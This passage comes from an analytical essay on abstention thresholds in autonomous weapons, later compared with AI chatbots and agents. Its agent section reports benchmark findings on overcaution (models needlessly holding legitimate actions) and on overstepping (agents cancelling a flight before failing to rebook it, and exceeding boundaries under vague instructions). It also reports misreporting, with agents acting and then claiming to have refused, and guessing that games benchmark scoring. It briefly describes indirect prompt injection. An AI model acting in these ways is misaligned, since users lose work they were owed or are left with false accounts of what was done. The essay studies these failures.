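That is a fair standard, but Trabucco and Heller, who are sympathetic to the reply, say that nobody has made the comparison systematically. They suggest breaking each decision into steps. Suppose an attacker sees a civilian truck full of building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, the attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies and not ammunition. If a machine is right 99 per cent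 of the time on each of the first three steps and 70 per cent of the time on the load, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 68 per cent of the time. Its confidence that the object is a truck may be justified and still give no information about the load.

The comparison also has to specify where the weapon is used. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* gives the example of a rifle, which may jam less often in a temperate forest than in a swamp or a sandy desert. A recogniser's ability to detect its own mistakes also varies with the place, but an army has more trouble noticing this than a jammed rifle, which is obvious to the person holding it.

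Supporters can accept all this and claim only that some machines can detect when their predictions are uncertain, in places where someone has tested them. That premise is believable, but the argument then no longer covers the first weeks of a war in a new country, before anyone has tested the machines there.

### What it costs to hold fire

A munition has no life to protect, but people may die if it doesn't fire. When the launcher-hunting munition doesn't strike an empty launcher in a field, its army can usually try again the next day. A ship's defensive gun can't try again later against an incoming missile, so abstaining in effect means letting the missile hit the ship.

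Under Chow's rule, the ship should fire if the probability that the object is a missile exceeds L/(L + M), where L is the number of people who die if the ship wrongly shoots down an aircraft and M is the number who die if it lets a missile through. Suppose a missile would kill 40 sailors. If the object might instead be a small plane with four people aboard, the threshold is 4/44, or 9 per cent. Counting deaths alone, the ship should fire even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the object is harmless, although the legal presumptions would rule that out. If it might be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the threshold is 150/190, or 79 per cent. A weapon that measures only its own doubt therefore cannot choose between firing and holding fire, because the same doubtful score can favour either, depending on how many lives are at risk from each error.

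Even critics of autonomous weapons treat missile defence as a special case. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, want people to choose the targets by default. For systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, they might let a machine select and attack targets by itself as long as a person can override it. They would require more human control over weapons that loiter, use learned decision-making or operate in swarms. The launcher-hunting munition loiters and uses learned decision-making, and an army that launched hundreds of them might also operate them as a swarm.

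Supporters could limit the premise to optional strikes, where little is lost by holding fire, but then they could rarely compare the machine with a frightened soldier. The alternative to a loitering munition is often an operator who watches video from a base far away and whose life isn't in danger either. The comparison favours the machine most at a checkpoint or in house-to-house fighting, where the soldier is at risk. But there the machine has to tell fighters from residents, which is much harder than telling a tank from a lorry.

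Fear can also return when somebody sets the threshold before the flight. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire has a strong reason to set it low, and the munition will then apply that low threshold very consistently.

People sometimes hold fire when the law would let them shoot. *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the philosopher Michael Walzer, describes soldiers who were reluctant to kill "naked soldiers", enemies caught off guard, even though they could lawfully do so. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* argues that autonomous weapons remove the opportunity for such choices, whether people make them from compassion, confusion or a whim. Wrongful deaths could therefore fall while total deaths rose. This doesn't refute the argument for weapons that abstain, because killing a lawful target is not wrongful harm in the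 argument's sense.

### Wider use

The fourth premise is the weakest. Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, an American weapon designed to hunt missile launchers, because they feared wrongful attacks, so it killed no lorry drivers. If they had fielded it with an abstention feature, any wrongful strike it made would have added to the total, unless the weapon replaced a worse kind of attack.

The same can happen with a weapon already in service. Commanders who keep a crude munition away from towns may allow a more selective one to fly there. Each step can look sensible, because the weapon is better and tests of it don't measure the extra exposure of civilians.

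There is little direct evidence on whether commanders use a weapon more widely once it can abstain, and no published study seems to have examined the question. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), an advocacy group, says that the use of AI in recent conflicts has been associated with more casualties, particularly in combination with weapons such as unguided bombs. This correlation concerns military AI in general, and it may arise because armies use AI most in their heaviest campaigns.

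The best reply is that wider use can be good. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, considers an autonomous anti-tank weapon that might attack construction machinery by mistake. It could still be the most discriminating weapon available against enemy armour that an army badly needs to destroy. If the army would otherwise have used artillery, civilians may be safer with the anti-tank weapon. Whether abstention helps therefore depends on what the army would have done without it.

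### Sending hundreds

A thought experiment shows how a more careful weapon can do more harm. All the numbers are invented.

One in five strikes by an army's older munition hits a lorry, so its commanders send only 20 a year, each of which strikes something. They are impressed by the replacement, which abstains on 99 per cent of the vehicles it examines and hits lorries in only 4 per cent of its strikes, so they send 500.

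Each new munition can examine 50 vehicles before its fuel runs out. It has a 1 per cent chance of striking each one, so the chance that it strikes at all is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. The 500 munitions make about 198 strikes.

| | Older munition | Munition that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions sent | 20 | 500 |
| Strikes | 20 | 198 |
| Share of strikes that hit lorries | 20% | 4% |
| Lorries hit | 4 | 8 |
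| Launchers hit | 16 | 190 |

The error rate per strike fell to a fifth of what it was, but the number of strikes rose tenfold, so twice as many lorries were hit. If the army had used about 250 munitions and made 100 strikes, the number of lorries hit would have stayed the same. Even with an abstention rate of 99 per cent, the munitions made about 200 strikes, because they examined nearly 20,000 vehicles between them.

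Supporters will point to the last row. To destroy 190 launchers with the older munition, the army would have needed about 238 strikes and hit about 48 lorries. If it was going to destroy those launchers anyway, the new weapon hit about 40 fewer lorries. If it would have stopped at 20 strikes, the new weapon hit four more lorries and 174 more launchers. That may be a good exchange if the launchers were firing on towns, and a bad one if they were sitting unused in a depot. The error rate per strike is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the exchange was good.

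The 4 per cent may not last, either. It would be right for an area with 50 launchers and 4,950 lorries if the recogniser passed 95 per cent of launchers and 4 lorries in every 10,000. Now suppose the first munitions destroy all the launchers and the army, unaware of this, sends another hundred. They make about 5,000 inspections, all of lorries, and hit about two of them. Every one of their strikes is wrongful, although the recogniser is exactly as good as before. (This treats each inspection as a separate chance of error. If the same few lorries fool the recogniser every time, the harm stops once the munitions have hit them, at least until more lorries like them drive in.)

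An army could prevent much of this by limiting the expected number of wrongful strikes in a whole campaign. With a limit of four and an error rate of 4 per cent, it would stop after 100 strikes and review the evidence. The draft text from Geneva already lists a limit on the number of engagements among its measures. But policy would have to set the limit, since a weapon's ability to abstain doesn't restrict how many such weapons an army launches.

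### Imitating whatever stops the weapon

An enemy has a reason to copy any feature that it knows will reliably make a weapon hold fire. It could paint red crosses on its launchers if the weapon spares anything with a red cross, or make them look unfamiliar if the weapon abstains on unfamiliar shapes.

Using a protected emblem to shield a launcher is perfidy, which the Protocol forbids, but ordinary camouflage is a lawful ruse. MinAI is therefore mainly vulnerable to illegal tricks, while a weapon that abstains when in doubt is also vulnerable to legal ones.

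Galliott and Scholz reply that false emblems could be fairly easy to catch. A red cross is conspicuous, surveillance can detect new ones, and an army can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also specify that the weapon responds only to *unexpected* protected objects, so an emblem that planners have already judged fake does not stop the attack.

That deals with deception but reduces the protection, because MinAI catches what the planners missed but doesn't correct their misjudgements. If they know about a clinic and wrongly decide that its emblem is fake, the weapon will attack it.

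Imitation can also harm people who aren't fighting. If enough launchers carry red crosses, commanders will start to discount the symbol or switch the feature off, and real ambulances will lose protection. This could leave some civilians worse off than if the weapon had never had the feature. Galliott and Scholz suggest international protections against such countermeasures, but argue that weapons should have MinAI even without them. They are probably right where the alternative is a weapon that ignores emblems, so long as commanders don't rely on the feature to attack places they would otherwise avoid.

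### Surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks surrender is harder for a machine to recognise than a tank or a submarine, because a person who surrenders becomes protected without becoming a different kind of object. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he accepts that machines may identify military equipment very accurately. To recognise surrender, though, a machine has to perceive what people are doing, such as dropping their weapons and leaving cover. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, and they can be false, so a machine may have to judge whether soldiers mean what they signal.

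Suppose the crew of a rocket launcher climb down and stand beside it with their hands up. The recogniser correctly identifies the launcher with a score of 0.999. A threshold on that score won't stop the munition from diving, even though the crew are no longer lawful targets. The munition would need a second recogniser for surrender, with its own tests and threshold.

Wood answers that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to guess what the soldier is thinking. Raised hands and white flags are visible patterns that machines can learn. He says that some existing systems already recognise them, though his evidence is reported claims about South Korean sentry guns. He adds that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it holds the pilot of a fast jet to a lower standard than an infantryman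 in the trench with the surrendering soldier. But a munition that circles slowly with a good camera has far more information than the pilot, so the lower standard helps it less.

People also disagree about how reliable the machine must be. Sparrow describes three standards: the actual record of soldiers in war, the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He doesn't choose between them. The difference between the first two matters because soldiers are sometimes negligent about surrender or don't bother to check, and a machine that only matched their record would repeat many of their wrongs.

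Sparrow prefers to avoid the problem by confining autonomous weapons to settings where surrender rarely arises or is easy to see. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender, while tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. He also considers radio beacons that signal surrender. Ships and armoured vehicles could carry them, but most irregular fighters couldn't, and soldiers whose beacon broke might have no way to surrender to a machine.

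Time also matters. Sparrow says that a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch at one of a few targets that somebody is already watching, so the person who launches it can check for surrender. On a "long leash", the weapon roams for a long time and selects targets that nobody has checked, and Sparrow is undecided whether this can be ethical. The launcher-hunting munition is on a long leash. Abstention lengthens the leash, because every vehicle the munition passes over keeps it in the air and adds to the time since a person last looked. Sending hundreds also adds to the risk, since Sparrow argues that the more units a weapon might strike, the greater the chance that one of them has surrendered.

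### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

Some people would reject these weapons even if they never made a mistake. The ICRC blog post *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues that a weapon should never pick out and attack a person unless people keep meaningful control over it. It cites Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, from May 2026, in which he warned that handing decisions about using force to machines destroys the basis on which any war could be justified. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a similar argument from human dignity, that only people should make decisions affecting the lives, bodies and property of those caught up in a war.

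Abstention doesn't answer this objection. A munition that declines to attack 99 out of 100 vehicles still decides by itself to attack the other one, and the people in that vehicle die because of a machine's decision.

Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines came to obey the law better than soldiers, a ban would mean preferring more deaths caused by people to fewer caused by machines. This is a strong reply to anyone who cares only about the number of deaths, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks the way a person dies also matters. Trabucco and Heller also assume that the machines would reduce deaths, which is the claim in dispute.

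*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* observes that people disagree about what dignity is and find the idea hard to apply. Those who want a ban have also struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Killing without anybody choosing the victim, for instance, is not unique to autonomous weapons, because old-fashioned mines do it too.

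The objection applies much less to MinAI than to Arkin's robots. When a person has chosen the target and the weapon can only call off the strike, no machine has decided that anyone should die. Someone who completely rejects autonomous weapons could still want that feature in every guided bomb, and would object only if an army used it as a reason to let the bomb choose its own targets.

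## Abstention in other AI systems

Designers of civilian software also want systems that abstain when they should. A chatbot built on a language model can reply that it doesn't know. A software agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as email, a command line or a payments system, can stop before it sends, deletes or pays. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that both often answer or act when they should abstain, partly for the same reasons as the munition. Agents also need permission to act, which the munition's confidence score did not cover. An agent can lack permission even when its confidence in the facts is high.

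### Questions with no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models decline questions they can't properly answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark has more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some are maths and science problems with necessary information removed. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people checked.

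Across 20 models, the share of these questions that a model declined ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a dataset of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. A version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step before answering made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they came from, and it fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length helped it solve more of the answerable problems but did not improve its abstention on the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset abstention got worse. The researchers suspect that the training reward pushes models towards definite answers.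 Instructions describing when not to answer improved abstention in both kinds of model.

All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Comparing each reasoning model with its parent is more useful, because it isolates the effect of the reasoning training.

The reasoning models' working often contained doubts, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. With the photographs of car models, a classifier's internal features predicted its mistakes better than its confidence score did. In each case, the system contained useful information about its own errors that its output didn't reflect.

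### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. They prove that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who pick models by these scores will tend to pick models that guess.

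Some of a language model's errors begin early in training, when it learns to imitate a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because no pattern links a person to a date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such errors are avoidable, because later training could teach the model to admit ignorance.

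They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is Chow's threshold with M equal to 1. For example, a penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9.

A later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. A simple safeguard made each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

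| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Wrong answers, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

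An army could create the same incentive by ranking competing munitions on the share of launchers they destroy. A supplier could then win by lowering its munition's strike threshold, unless the score also penalised strikes on lorries.

### Stopping partway through an answer

Conformal methods offer another way to set the threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues cite *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) among the approaches that use self-consistency, the degree to which a model's repeated answers agree. A developer could use a calibration set of questions with known answers to choose how much agreement to require before the model replies. As with the munition, any guarantee would be an average over cases like those in the calibration set, and users may soon ask about other things. Measuring agreement also doesn't detect a mistake that the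 model repeats every time.

A system can also decide to abstain while it is still working. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that solve maths problems in a long series of written steps. After each token, which is a word or part of one, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The system stops when this estimate falls below the value of the fallback, which might be a stronger model or a human expert. If handing over a problem is worth 0.3 of a right answer, the system stops when the estimated chance of success drops below 0.3.

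Davidov and colleagues prove that, with accurate estimates, this rule does at least as well as deciding from the question alone or never abstaining. It can do worse than waiting to decide until a fixed later point if reasoning that seemed likely to fail would have recovered.

They tested the rule on competition problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 43 per cent when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 per cent of the problems, it was right on 91 per cent of those it answered, compared with 75 per cent for the best alternative method. Out of a hundred problems, it would answer ten and get nine right, but it would leave unanswered about 34 others that it would have solved. For Phi-3, a weaker model, accuracy rose from 16 to 64 per cent at the same abstention rate, compared with 34 per cent for the best alternative.

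Abandoning a calculation partway is similar to the munition pulling out of a dive when its score drops, or to the simulated spacecraft that stopped following its learned policy in wind. But an abandoned calculation wastes only computing time, whereas the munition is still in the air, and an agent that stops halfway may already have changed something.

### Agents that act first and object afterwards

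*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Leading models cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement, and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The reply alone would look like a sensible abstention, but the user has lost the original seat.

To measure such failures, they built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a record that contradicts another. The agent should complete one task and decline the other, and it gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25 per cent. For tasks that change something, the researchers check the log of the agent's actions as well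 as its final message, which catches agents that act and then claim to have refused.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, while 13 models got fewer than half right. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these results are much more recent than those for unanswerable questions. A model's skill at completing tasks was only weakly related to its skill at declining them. Language models generated the tasks, which is a weakness, but three people each checked 100 pairs and rated at least 94 per cent of them as well designed.

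*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found almost the opposite problem. Each model saw a single proposed action, such as sending a payment or changing a live system, with all the relevant evidence, and had to allow the action or hold it for review. Across 30 model configurations and 106 scenarios, models held 28.1 per cent of the actions they should have allowed, and allowed 1.0 per cent of those they should have held.

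Many scenarios copy real incidents. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients although a legal review has found the method unlawful, and all 30 configurations held the notices. In its counterpart, an agent has one debt notice to send, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful and correct. Twenty-four of the 30 held it anyway. Overall, models were right on 98.5 per cent of the famous incidents but only 63.8 per cent of the counterparts. They seem to have reacted partly to the resemblance to famous incidents, so the very low rate of wrongly allowed actions may not carry over to dangers that look unfamiliar.

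Serdar and Mertayak wrote the labels themselves, and the right answer is sometimes debatable. When they used the majority view of three other raters instead, wrongful holds rose to 41.1 per cent and wrongful approvals fell to 0.36 per cent, so the rate of wrongful holds was still much higher.

The two tests probably disagree because they put the model in different positions. Liu and colleagues gave it a job to finish and often left it to discover the problem while working, whereas Serdar and Mertayak asked it to judge somebody else's proposal with the evidence already provided. Serdar and Mertayak also cite UnderSpecBench, a test with deliberately vague instructions, in which between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs overstepped at least one boundary. This explanation is an inference, and a fair test of it would put the same models in both positions on the same tasks. If it is right, making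 agents more cautious in all situations would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

According to Serdar and Mertayak, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can already send a planned action to a separate model or classifier for review before it takes effect. Arkin's governor similarly reviews a weapon's planned action before the weapon carries it out.

### Certain of the facts but not authorised

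An AI agent should not delete a customer's database if the customer never agreed to the deletion. This holds even if the agent is correctly 99.9 per cent sure that it has found the right database, that the command will work, and that no backup exists.

More evidence about the database won't help, because the agent needs a decision from someone entitled to make it. To separate permission from knowledge, Serdar and Mertayak keep the action the same and vary whether the agent may take it, whereas UnderSpecBench varies how much the agent knows. Liu and colleagues mix the two, since their agents sometimes lack information and sometimes face a high-stakes action.

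A model can estimate the probability that a customer has signed an approval, because that question has a true answer. But predicting that the customer would approve if asked does not give the model permission. If an agent deletes 100 databases based on such predictions and 99 of them are correct, it deletes one database against its owner's wishes and the other 99 without permission, even if nobody complains.

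A conformal guarantee likewise can limit how often an agent is wrong about what customers want, but it can't substitute for their consent. The safer design checks for a record of permission, such as a signed approval or a list of allowed actions, and treats a missing record as a refusal.

The same distinction applies to the munition, which may correctly identify a launcher that stands beside a full clinic or one whose crew has surrendered. Arkin's governor handles this better than a plain threshold because it checks certainty and permission separately. Learning to defer, in its basic form, depends only on who is more likely to be right.

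### How far the weapon resembles the others

Five questions help show which results carry over from one kind of system to another. In the table, entries marked with a dagger are inferences, and published work supports the rest.

| | Weapon | Medical classifier | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is inaction harmless? | For optional strikes, mostly; against an incoming missile, no† | Only if a clinician takes the case† | Mostly† | Often not |
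| Is the act reversible? | No† | Often, until treatment starts† | The reply itself changes nothing | Sometimes not |
| Do true outcomes become known? | Mainly for vehicles it strikes† | Often, from later diagnosis | Seldom† | Not always |
| Is a competent person available? | Only with a working link and enough time | Usually | The user is, but may not know the answer† | Usually, though approvals are tiring |
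| Does an opponent choose the inputs? | Yes | Rarely† | Sometimes† | Sometimes |

Research on abstention often assigns no penalty to inaction. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) do this explicitly in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their system checks scientific claims, with no penalty for abstaining and the largest penalty for endorsing a false claim. Under these penalties alone, the best policy would be to abstain on everything, so they also control the share of claims that the system answers. Setting no penalty for abstention is reasonable when a scientist can read the evidence instead. It also suits a munition over an empty field fairly well, but it is unsuitable for a ship under missile attack.

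Serdar and Mertayak count every needless hold on an agent's action as an error. If an agent proposed 200 legitimate actions a day and its reviewer wrongly held 28.1 per cent of them, somebody would have to deal with about 56 unnecessary requests a day. The real number is probably lower, because the test concentrates on hard cases. Serdar and Mertayak also describe Anthropic's classifier as a way to reduce approval fatigue, the software equivalent of the munition operator's queue.

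Chatbots and agents differ in whether their mistakes can be reversed. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that only answers questions can't change anything around it, so the worst result is a wrong answer. That understates the harm if an owner gives a dog the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, but the owner has a chance to check the answer first. The user whose flight was cancelled had no such chance, because the agent cancelled it before the user heard about it.

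Agents also differ from medical classifiers in how soon anyone notices a mistake. CoDoC's designers could use past cases with confirmed diagnoses, but an agent's error can go unnoticed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested ways for an agent to edit program files. When an edit referred to a line by number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit corrupted the file without raising an error in 99.1 per cent of cases. A developer who counts only reported failures would therefore set the agent's threshold too low. Althoubi also tested an automatic check on commands before they run, which caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of valid ones. The check doesn't rely on the agent's confidence, but it would pass a correctly typed command to delete the wrong customer's files.

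AI agents read text that other people wrote, so an opponent can hide instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will follow them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. It manipulates the agent's input, much as an enemy who drapes netting over a launcher manipulates the munition's. Defences have a drawback here too. *The Autonomy Tax*, a paper cited by Serdar and Mertayak, reports that agents trained to resist these attacks begin to refuse legitimate work.

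The software agent is therefore the closest of the three civilian systems to the weapon, and results from chatbots and hospitals carry over less well. Even the agent, though, usually has more time than the weapon. If it asks on Friday for permission to delete a database and nobody replies, it can leave the database alone and ask again on Monday.
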